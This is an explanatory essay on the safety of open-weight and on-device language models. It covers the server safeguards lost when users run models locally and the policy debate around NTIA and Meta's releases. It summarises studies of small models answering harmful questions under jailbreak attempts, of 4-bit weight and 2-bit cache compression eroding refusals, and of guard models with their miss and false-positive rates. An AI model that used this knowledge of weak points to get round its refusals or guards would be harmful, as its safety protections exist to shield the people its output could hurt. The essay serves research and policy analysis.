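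Small models mostly benefit from this process, while large releases raise the baseline. Kimi K3 was already ahead, so Muse Glimmer didn't raise the highest score among open models. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced one such large release. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Six months earlier, Meta had relied partly on monitoring to make the original Muse Spark acceptable. It gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and said the model met its framework's thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't compare the model's risks with those of existing open models or explain what replaced the monitoring. If Meta's next laptop model is as good at virology as Muse Spark was in April, the company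 may be able to say truthfully that a stronger open model already exists.

Meta also promoted Muse Spark Open for local use, on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. Few people will buy that hardware, but a model that runs on desktop computers is no longer necessarily small or weak.

Tying safety checks to the frontier has a similar effect. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter ones for models well below it. This directs effort to the newest dangers. But as the frontier advances, the same level of ability comes to receive lighter checks, even though it is no less dangerous. They also warn that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow, since people may later fine-tune the model to weaken its protections.

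A series of uplift studies with a fixed comparison group would best show whether risk is building up in this way. Each year, researchers could give some people the latest open models and others only search engines and textbooks. If the first group's advantage kept growing while every developer reported adding almost nothing, the releases would be adding up to a risk that no one had approved. If the advantage stayed flat, the developers would have been right that their releases added almost nothing. Until someone runs these studies, the size of the effect is a matter of judgement, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists the amount of risk that open weights add as an open question.

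Developers' own decisions would also help show whether each release makes the next one easier to justify. A company could publish a score above which it will not release weights, whatever its competitors have done, and then keep to that limit when a rival releases a stronger model. If companies instead raise their limits soon after a rival's release, that would suggest that earlier releases are making later ones easier to justify.

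## Which safeguards disappear when the user runs the model?

When a model runs locally, only the user sees the prompts, so the developer can't read a question about a medical problem or a request to write scam emails. The developer therefore can't offer complete privacy and also watch for misuse. A phone could check conversations itself and report suspicious ones, but then at least a judgement about the user's private messages would leave the device.

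### What the provider can no longer do

Misuse detection is one of the safeguards a provider has on its own servers. The table compares these safeguards for a server model, a closed model built into a phone (such as Gemini Nano) and an open model that the user runs.

| Safeguard | Server model | Closed model on a phone | Open model run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and replies | Yes | Yes, if the owner builds them into the phone | Only if the app's developer adds them |
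| Misuse detection | Yes, including patterns over time | No, if prompts stay on the phone | No |
| Account bans | Yes | The owner could cut off an app, but without prompts as evidence | No |
| Rate limits | Yes | Yes | No, only the speed of the hardware |
| Corrections after release | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, through updates | A new version, which users can ignore |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Usually, through an update | No |

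Keeping prompts private rules out only one safeguard, misuse detection, though it also weakens bans, which need evidence of misuse. The other safeguards disappear because the weights are open. Google, for example, keeps Gemini Nano's prompts on the phone but still filters them, limits how often apps can use the model, and replaces old versions.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. If the model runs on the developer's servers, it can be fixed for everyone the same day, but with an open model the developer has to publish a better version and ask people to switch. An app maker can pass the fix on in an update, though people who downloaded the weights themselves may never hear about it.

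Licences offer a weak version of bans and withdrawal. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, Meta can end the permission of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but it depends on other people to notice them, and it can't check whether the person has deleted the model.

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) gives an idea of how much safety a server can add. It describes a system in which a 28-million-parameter model on the device begins each reply and a large cloud model finishes it. Of 80 prompts that a model shouldn't answer directly, the small model explicitly refused 31. The cloud model steered 33 of the other 49 replies to something harmless, which raised the share handled safely from 39% to 80%. The benefit would probably be smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, which can recognise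 more harmful requests by itself.

In the *Gemma* technical report, Google treated malicious fine-tuning and the loss of server-side filters as separate problems. It discussed filters as protection for developers and users against a model's unintended behaviour, and offered filtered training data, safety tests and a developer toolkit as substitutes. It said it could not prevent malicious fine-tuning, and offered only terms of use and a promise of more research in response.

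### Training the model to refuse

Every copy of a model includes its safety training. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that training works in 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 70 harmful questions in 14 categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm, and had another model judge the replies. The table shows how often some of the models answered when the researchers asked without trying to trick them. The last two rows are larger models they tested for comparison.

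| Model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 12.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.3% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 71.4% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 75.7% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.0% |

The models from Google, Meta and Microsoft refused roughly as often as the two larger ones. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because each of the 70 questions is worth 1.4 points. But 22 of the 59 small models answered more than half of the requests, so small open models vary widely in how often they refuse.

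Among the small models, how well they resisted attempts to trick them had almost no relationship with size and depended more on training. One version of MiniCPM 2B answered 18.6% of the direct requests, while a version trained further on preferred responses answered 45.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training can weaken refusals if it rewards helpfulness without enough safety examples.

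An answer to a harmful question isn't always useful to the person asking. When the researchers asked a TinyLlama model how to hurt people, it mostly repeated generic phrases. This limits the harm from small models in subjects where details matter. It offers less protection against fraud, one of the categories where the models complied most often, because a scam email needs little technical detail.

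Some apparent refusals are failures to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had marked as harmless, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model avoided the task because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. If a developer improves a model's Hindi without also training it to refuse in Hindi, the model could become more dangerous in that language.

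### Does compression weaken refusals?

Developers test the original model, but people usually run a compressed copy, often made by a third party. Developers check that such copies are still capable but may not check that they still refuse harmful requests. For example, Meta's Llama 3.2 model card compares the 4-bit versions with the originals on mathematics, reasoning, tool use and other skills, but gives no refusal scores.

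Researchers disagree about whether compression weakens refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models in several compressed formats and found some severe losses in refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) preregistered its main tests and covered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the table, GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and MLX are ways of making a 4-bit copy of a model.

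| Model | 4-bit format | Change in refusals | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | 68 points fewer | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | 62 points fewer | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | 11 points more | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | 23 points fewer | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 21 points fewer | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MLX default | 10 points less compliance | Kaya |
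| Gemma 2 2B | NF4 | 3 points fewer | Li and colleagues |
| Phi-3.5-mini | NF4 | 2 points more | Li and colleagues |

The studies used different prompts and scoring, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. Even so, the same model can become much less safe in one format and slightly safer in another.

The NF4 rows come from subtraction. Li and colleagues reported that 21 of Llama 3.2 1B's 100 responses changed, five of them from refusal to compliance. The other 16 must have gone from compliance to refusal, for a net gain of 11 refusals. In the researchers' own figures, only one of the six models, Gemma 2 2B, refused less overall at 4 bits, yet they concluded that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Their scoring was also crude, because it counted any reply containing a word such as "sorry" or "illegal" as a refusal, even if the model went on to help.

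Kadadekar's most worrying result is that the usual quality checks would have missed the problem. One measure of Llama 3.2 1B's text quality rose by about 8 points as the model lost most of its refusals. When an AI judge assessed the replies, the largest changes in refusals were somewhat smaller, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for laptops, the judge found no change above 3 points in any of the six models.

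Kaya's experiment helps explain the conflict. The 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 prompts designed to trick it, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. In a different test, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

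Kaya then gave the first two models random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors. On average, these had almost no effect. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated change in behaviour. So the effect depends on exactly how each weight is rounded, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. Q4_K_M again caused no significant change in either model.

A single example is weak evidence of whether compression makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Even 8-bit compression, which left the overall rate about the same, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. Li and colleagues show a compressed model writing a phishing email that the original refused to write, but another prompt might have shown the reverse.

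Results for somewhat larger models are mostly milder. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that AWQ and GPTQ each raised Gemma 7B's share of safe answers by less than a percentage point, while AWQ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share from 83.3% to 80.6%. But *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit compression increased deception and compliance with unsafe requests, even though the model still followed clear instructions well.

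Software can also compress the key-value cache, the working memory that fills up during a long conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that refusals changed little at 4 bits but collapsed at 2 bits. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests normally, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit one. An app maker who compresses the cache to fit longer conversations on a phone could therefore weaken the model's refusals without changing its weights.

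### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text. Harmless fine-tuning also left the protection in place, though it weakened some other safeguards.

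Filtering harmful material out of the training data is the most promising substitute for these safeguards against people determined to misuse a model, because it leaves less for them to unlock. But it works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A developer can't remove everything that helps a model write a convincing scam without also removing what it needs to write a good job application. The filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't fix models that are already public.

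Google also filtered the training data for the first Gemma models, but its aim was to make unsafe replies less likely. It removed harmful or low-quality text and some personal information. This filtering is useful for ordinary users, but it isn't evidence that the models lacked dangerous knowledge.

### Guard models

A guard model can do the server's filtering on the device. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's first guard model, which had 7 billion parameters. Meta wrote in its Llama 3.2 announcement that it had cut Llama Guard 3 1B from 2,858 MB to 438 MB.

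Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, explain how:

1. They removed 4 of the model's 16 layers and narrowed the rest, which reduced it to about 2.1 GB.
2. They stored most of the remaining weights at 4 bits, which brought it to 0.9 GB.
3. They did the same for the embedding layer, which brought it to 0.5 GB.
4. They shrank the output layer. A chatbot must be able to produce any of about 128,000 tokens, but a guard needs only 20, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories. This saved another 131 MB.

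They also used distillation from a guard with 8 billion parameters to recover lost accuracy.

Meta measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard wrongly flags.

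| Language | Compressed guard: F1 | Compressed guard: false positives | 8B guard: F1 | 8B guard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.904 | 8.4% | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| French | 0.873 | 7.2% | 0.943 | 3.6% |
| German | 0.847 | 13.5% | 0.877 | 3.2% |
| Spanish | 0.855 | 8.4% | 0.875 | 2.3% |
| Hindi | 0.782 | 10.4% | 0.871 | 5.0% |
| Vietnamese | 0.825 | 13.0% | 0.890 | 3.4% |

If precision and recall are about equal, the English score means the guard misses roughly one unsafe item in ten. It also flags about one safe item in twelve in English and one in seven in German. This false-positive rate may be lower in everyday use if Meta's internal test contains many borderline cases. But if the guard keeps blocking users' innocent questions, the developer has a reason to switch it off.

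In Fedorov and colleagues' results, the compressed guard had a lower false-positive rate than the uncompressed 1B version only in English. In German, the rate rose from 6.0% to 13.5%. The results therefore don't support their claim that the compressed guard did better on both measures in English and five other languages.

The guard also takes up memory that the main model could use. PrismML reported that a 12 GB iPhone lets one app use about half of the phone's memory. The table applies that proportion to other phones and uses Meta's memory measurements for 4-bit Llama 3.2 models on an Android phone.

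| Phone's memory | Left for the app beside the 1B model | Guard's share | Left for the app beside the 3B model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 127 MB | Doesn't fit | None | Doesn't fit |
| 8 GB | 2,175 MB | 20% | 370 MB | Doesn't fit |
| 12 GB | 4,223 MB | 10% | 2,418 MB | 18% |

These shares are probably too low, because 438 MB is only the size of the guard's file. If the guard needs about 830 MB of extra working memory, as Llama 3.2 1B does, it would take nearly 60% of the space left beside the 1B model on an 8 GB phone. The app could load the two models in turn, but that would make the user wait.

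Checking also takes time. On a Motorola Razr phone, the guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token. If it checks the prompt before the main model starts, a local reply no longer feels instantaneous. If it also checks the reply, the app must either hold back the text until the check is done or show text that the guard might reject.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the uncompressed Llama Guard 3 1B roughly halved the success rate of most kinds of attempts to trick small models, but reduced it by only 2% for one kind. Another light defence, which splits the words of a prompt differently, worked better against many attempts but also made the models misinterpret prompts, such as when one read "identity theft" as "identify the ft".

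A developer can also leave the guard out. Meta includes it in its demonstration apps, but the Llama 3.2 licence doesn't require a guard. According to *MOMAT* (2026), compressed models on edge devices typically run without a separate safety model.

### Ordinary users and people intent on misuse

The substitutes may be enough for a well-meaning user of a finished app. A homework app with a well-trained model and a guard will refuse most bad requests, and a child using it is unlikely to replace the weights. The app's maker can also fix problems through updates. People who download a model file and chat with it directly have less protection, since they get only the refusals built into that copy.

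Users may also get a copy that someone has tampered with. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a guard for phones designed partly to protect people who unknowingly download a small model that an attacker has altered. Wang and colleagues advise downloading models only from verified sources.

Someone intent on misuse faces few of these obstacles. They can choose a model that rarely refuses, use a program without a guard, or retrain the model. Licence terms won't stop someone already willing to break the law. Of the three substitutes, only filtering the training data doesn't depend on the user's cooperation.

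Defenders of local models can reply that writing harmful text is only one step towards causing harm, and that other organisations control the later steps. A scammer has to send the message through an email or phone company, which can block it, and receive the money through a bank, which can stop the payment. App stores can remove an app built for harassment. Police can investigate fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email, and a seized computer may contain readable prompts, as Murtuza found in forensic tests.

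This defence is fairly strong against scams and spam, which many companies already look for. It works less well on a laptop, where people can install programs without an app store, and against someone planning violence alone, who may not contact any company before acting. Police also usually arrive after the harm, which may be tolerable when a bank can refund the victim but not when the attack could kill many people.

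## How did the argument enter policy debates?

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, invited public comments for a study President Biden had ordered of powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. It asked whether some ways of using an open model, including "local hosting" and "edge deployment", bring more benefit or more risk than others. Meta described the benefits of private, fast, offline use, but it defended open release on other grounds.

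### What the companies told NTIA

Six months before it released Llama 3.2, Meta (2024) told NTIA that people who host an open model locally don't send their data to the model's provider. Meta wrote that this matters for confidential or classified information, and gave the example of Meditron, an open medical model that hospitals can run while keeping patient data on their own machines. It listed shorter delays, privacy and possibly lower costs as benefits of running models on phones, tablets and laptops. But it also said that these devices have less computing power, which can make a model less accurate, and that a model on a device is harder to maintain and update.

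When NTIA asked about risk, Meta used different arguments. It wanted the agency to judge open models by their marginal risk, compared with older technology and with closed models. For example, it argued that an open model that writes phishing emails doesn't necessarily add risk, because criminals sent such emails long before language models existed. Meta also argued that closed models create an "illusion of security", since their weights can leak, and that outsiders who can inspect an open model find its faults sooner.

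Meta's argument about outside inspection works better for ordinary software than for models because, as Meta admitted, a provider can't patch an open model as it would a program. Meta described how researchers had found ways to make BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot, remember false information. Their findings helped Meta make BlenderBot 3 more resistant but didn't protect anyone still running BlenderBot 2.

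Meta emphasized American interests more than privacy. It warned that other countries would take the lead if the United States restricted open models. None of the four recommendations in its summary concerns privacy or devices.

Five weeks after releasing the first Gemma models, Google wrote in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) that it releases AI systems only when the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and that Gemma had met this standard. The response's summary mentions innovation and competition but not private, fast or offline use.

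Google was more cautious than Meta about future models. It wrote that some might have such dangerous capabilities, for instance in developing hacking tools, that there should be "a presumption against the open release of their weights". It suggested that developers might have to offer their most capable models through their own servers for a long period without major safety incidents before releasing the weights. It also advised NTIA to consider a model's capabilities separately from its size, which implies that fitting on a phone is not evidence that a model is safe.

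Google also wanted legal responsibility to fall mainly on whoever is closest to the product's end use, because the original developer can't check what people do with an open model. With a phone app, that would usually be the app's maker, but if someone downloads a model and runs it directly, it would be the user, who may be the person causing the harm.

Microsoft (2024) recommended voluntary frameworks for releasing models and said risk assessments should consider which features of open weights create risk, the marginal risk compared with existing systems, and how well protections work in realistic use. These criteria don't include whether a model runs privately on someone's device.

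Some smaller organisations emphasised privacy more. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open source, selected and summarised some of the comments in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes open models, argued that restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit. It wrote that open models are cheaper to run and serve people who must protect privacy strictly, as in medicine, government benefits and personal finance. Stability AI, best known for image models, also listed privacy among the benefits of open models.

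Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more reserved. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), he wrote that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software, with important differences. He also thought rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones. This hasn't happened so far. Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in 2026, so a policy that relied on a long delay between closed and open models would have had little time to work.

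### How NTIA weighed the benefits

NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report opens with three benefits of open models: more people can take part in AI research and development, a few large developers have less control of the market, and users can run models without sharing data with third parties. Data protection was therefore one of the agency's main reasons for valuing open weights, while speed and offline use were not on this opening list.

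NTIA also wrote that running a model on one's own computing power can be important for confidentiality in fields such as healthcare and finance, but that doing so "limits the capacity to monitor model use and misuse". The companies rarely connected privacy with this loss of monitoring in their launch announcements.

NTIA also pointed out that legal measures such as takedown requests are less likely to work for small models. Large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, but if someone runs a small model on a laptop, there is no hosting company to receive the request.

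NTIA's three conditions for marginal risk also apply to benefits. The table applies them to two examples that NTIA didn't itself test.

| Condition | Private assistant on a phone | Hospital analysing patient records with a large open model on its own server |
|---|---|---|
| Greater with open weights than closed ones | No, where a closed model such as Gemini Nano can do the job | Yes, unless a closed developer would install its model there |
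| Greater than smaller models and other technology provide | No, because the assistant is itself a small model | Only for work that small models do badly |
| Additional to existing open models | Only where the new model is better | Only where the new model is better |

Under this method, the hospital's privacy can be a reason to release a large open model, but the phone user's privacy matters very little. Most of what the companies said about phones also fell outside NTIA's study, because the study excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

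The agency knew that the 10-billion-parameter limit might become outdated. It called many models below that size "highly capable" and warned that better designs and training could give them capabilities that had once required larger models. Phone models such as Gemma 4 E2B have since gained such capabilities. A government that still used the limit would exclude models about as capable as some it would have studied in 2024.

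NTIA also disagreed with Meta about phishing, at least in emphasis. It wrote that the extra help open weights give with phishing and other social engineering might be the most significant near-term cyber risk, though it considered the overall effect uncertain. This matters for small models because writing a convincing email takes much less ability than finding a new software flaw. NTIA also reported that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet.

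In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government leave existing open models unrestricted and monitor the risks. Officials would gather evidence, including on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and evaluate it against agreed warning signs. If the risks grew, they could restrict access to a model or take other measures. In a fact sheet published with the report, NTIA (2024) emphasised that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

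The Center for Cybersecurity Policy quotes the agency as finding that models were changing too quickly to say whether the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. In the same passage, the agency says the government should consider intervening when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". This standard favours open release in uncertain cases. It would protect a dangerous phone model less from intervention, however, because other small models already provide most of the privacy, leaving a smaller marginal benefit for the risks to outweigh.

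Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that supports open technology, welcomed NTIA's finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. NTIA had said the evidence was also too weak to rule out future restrictions. It said this uncertainty might persist because researchers mostly study models after their release. By the time they find a serious danger, people may already have copies of the model.

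### Sensitive data in later policy

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the White House published America's AI Action Plan that July. The plan encouraged open models partly on the grounds that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they can't send to the companies that sell closed models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers but called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

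This is the on-device argument applied to organisations. A bank or ministry that runs an open model on its own servers gets much the same privacy as a person who runs one on a laptop, and it can run a much larger model. As with personal devices, this privacy doesn't require an open release, because a developer could supply a closed model under a private contract, as Mistral offered to do with Ministral 3B. Open weights make the organisation less dependent on the developer's agreement and prices.

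A separate section of the plan covered risk and called for the government to test frontier models for national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan didn't specify how much danger would be acceptable in return for keeping sensitive data in-house.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation that other providers have to prepare. Lawmakers gave research, innovation and economic growth as reasons for favouring such releases. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

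Small models are far below that limit. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, a model the size of Llama 3.2 3B would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach the limit. The Act therefore treats small open models leniently because training them takes little computation, regardless of whether they run on a phone or a server. But computation is an imperfect measure of danger, partly because distillation can make a small model more capable than the computation used to train it would suggest.

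### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg had made the sensitive-data argument in very similar terms a year before the Action Plan. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, he wrote that many organisations can't send sensitive data to closed models through the cloud. He argued that open models solve this because people can run them wherever they want. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model released that day, was too big for an ordinary laptop, so people could only choose which servers to run it on.

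He addressed misuse separately in his essay, arguing that the first question should be whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find through a search engine. He also expected governments and large institutions to keep attackers in check by running similar models with far more computing power. Time reported that he considered most concerns about open release unfounded and presented Meta's strategy as a way to make AI more democratic.

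A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported, though he still wanted to empower people as much as possible. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that he said on an earnings call that his thinking hadn't particularly changed, because Meta had always kept some models closed. He also told investors that some models were becoming too big for many other people to use, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. By that reasoning, small models would be the easiest to justify releasing.

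Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models too. Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, in August and promoted it for offline use on laptops.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer essay published the same day, Zuckerberg proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him calling open-source models a "positive and important force" against centralisation. This argument doesn't depend on anyone running the models locally.

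The essay does promise privacy, but for a different kind of product. Zuckerberg wrote that everyone would have a personal agent that works around the clock and that nobody else could see the information it handles, much as encryption protects messages on WhatsApp. People would reach it through any device, including glasses, and could bid for more computing power in an auction. This sounds more like a service on Meta's servers than a model on a laptop. If Meta can make it as private as Zuckerberg promises, users won't need open weights to keep their data from the company.

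Axios pointed out that Meta's policies at the time let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its service, although it had recently added an incognito mode. To rely on Meta's promise of privacy, users therefore have to trust a company that has benefited from their data. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agreed with Zuckerberg about spreading AI more widely but called him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. If the weights are open, people who distrust Meta can run its model without sending the company anything.

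### The larger model that followed

In August, Meta had also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It released them about nine weeks later, on 15 October 2026, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning it the same day.

Meta still presented local use as a reason for the release, writing that people should have "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". The model would need about 1,632 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it must be compressed to fit on the two Mac Studios that Meta suggested. At 8 bits it would need 816 GB. Meta gives a memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second for each computer. At 8 bits, the formula for generation speed therefore gives a limit of about 29 tokens per second if the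 two computers work in turn, which is fast enough for comfortable reading.

Most people will have to use the model on someone else's server. Seven hosting platforms, including Groq and Together AI, offered it on the first day. Their customers give up the privacy and offline use of a local model but can choose between companies. An organisation with enough hardware can still run the model on its own servers.

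The larger model also has a more restrictive licence than Muse Glimmer, the laptop model. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but chose its own Muse Model License for the larger model, with commercial terms that let "many developers" use it for free.

Meta's case for open release had moved far from small models by the time it released Muse Spark Open in 2026. In 2025 Zuckerberg had doubted the value of releasing models too big for most people to run, but Muse Spark Open was such a model, and Meta advertised it for the home. Meta described the release as a way to bring the benefits of advanced AI to everyone and to help safety research across the field, reasons that don't depend on the model being small or running locally.

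Other companies made a similar case based on national strength. In July 2026, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which begins with the history of open-source software and its role in supporting the internet. Meta had told NTIA in 2024 that American open models should become the world's standard. This argument, too, applies more naturally to a country's strongest models than to those that run on phones.

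### Misuse and control over data

Defenders of open weights often focus on the people who use the models, while critics focus on the people harmed by them. According to Time, AI safety critics said that open release had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to much worse. The privacy of a local model doesn't help the person shown in a deepfake, and it may protect the person who made it.

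Defenders of open release worry that restrictions would harm law-abiding users. EleutherAI's example of medicine is a good one, because a clinic may have a duty to keep patient records away from outside companies. If new releases were restricted, the clinic could keep the models it already has, but it would have to choose between an ageing model it controls and a newer one on a provider's servers, unless the provider agreed to install the newer one locally.

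A government could try to satisfy both sides by restricting only the most dangerous open models. The clinic could keep using a capable small model, and the critics would get limits on the systems they fear most. Officials would have to decide which models count as dangerous. A limit on parameters is easy to apply, but NTIA and Google both warned in 2024 that size doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do. A limit based on capability would match the danger more closely, but someone would have to test each model before release, including versions altered for misuse. If a laptop model failed the tests, officials would have to decide whether the danger justified keeping its weights closed, which would leave some users without a better private assistant.
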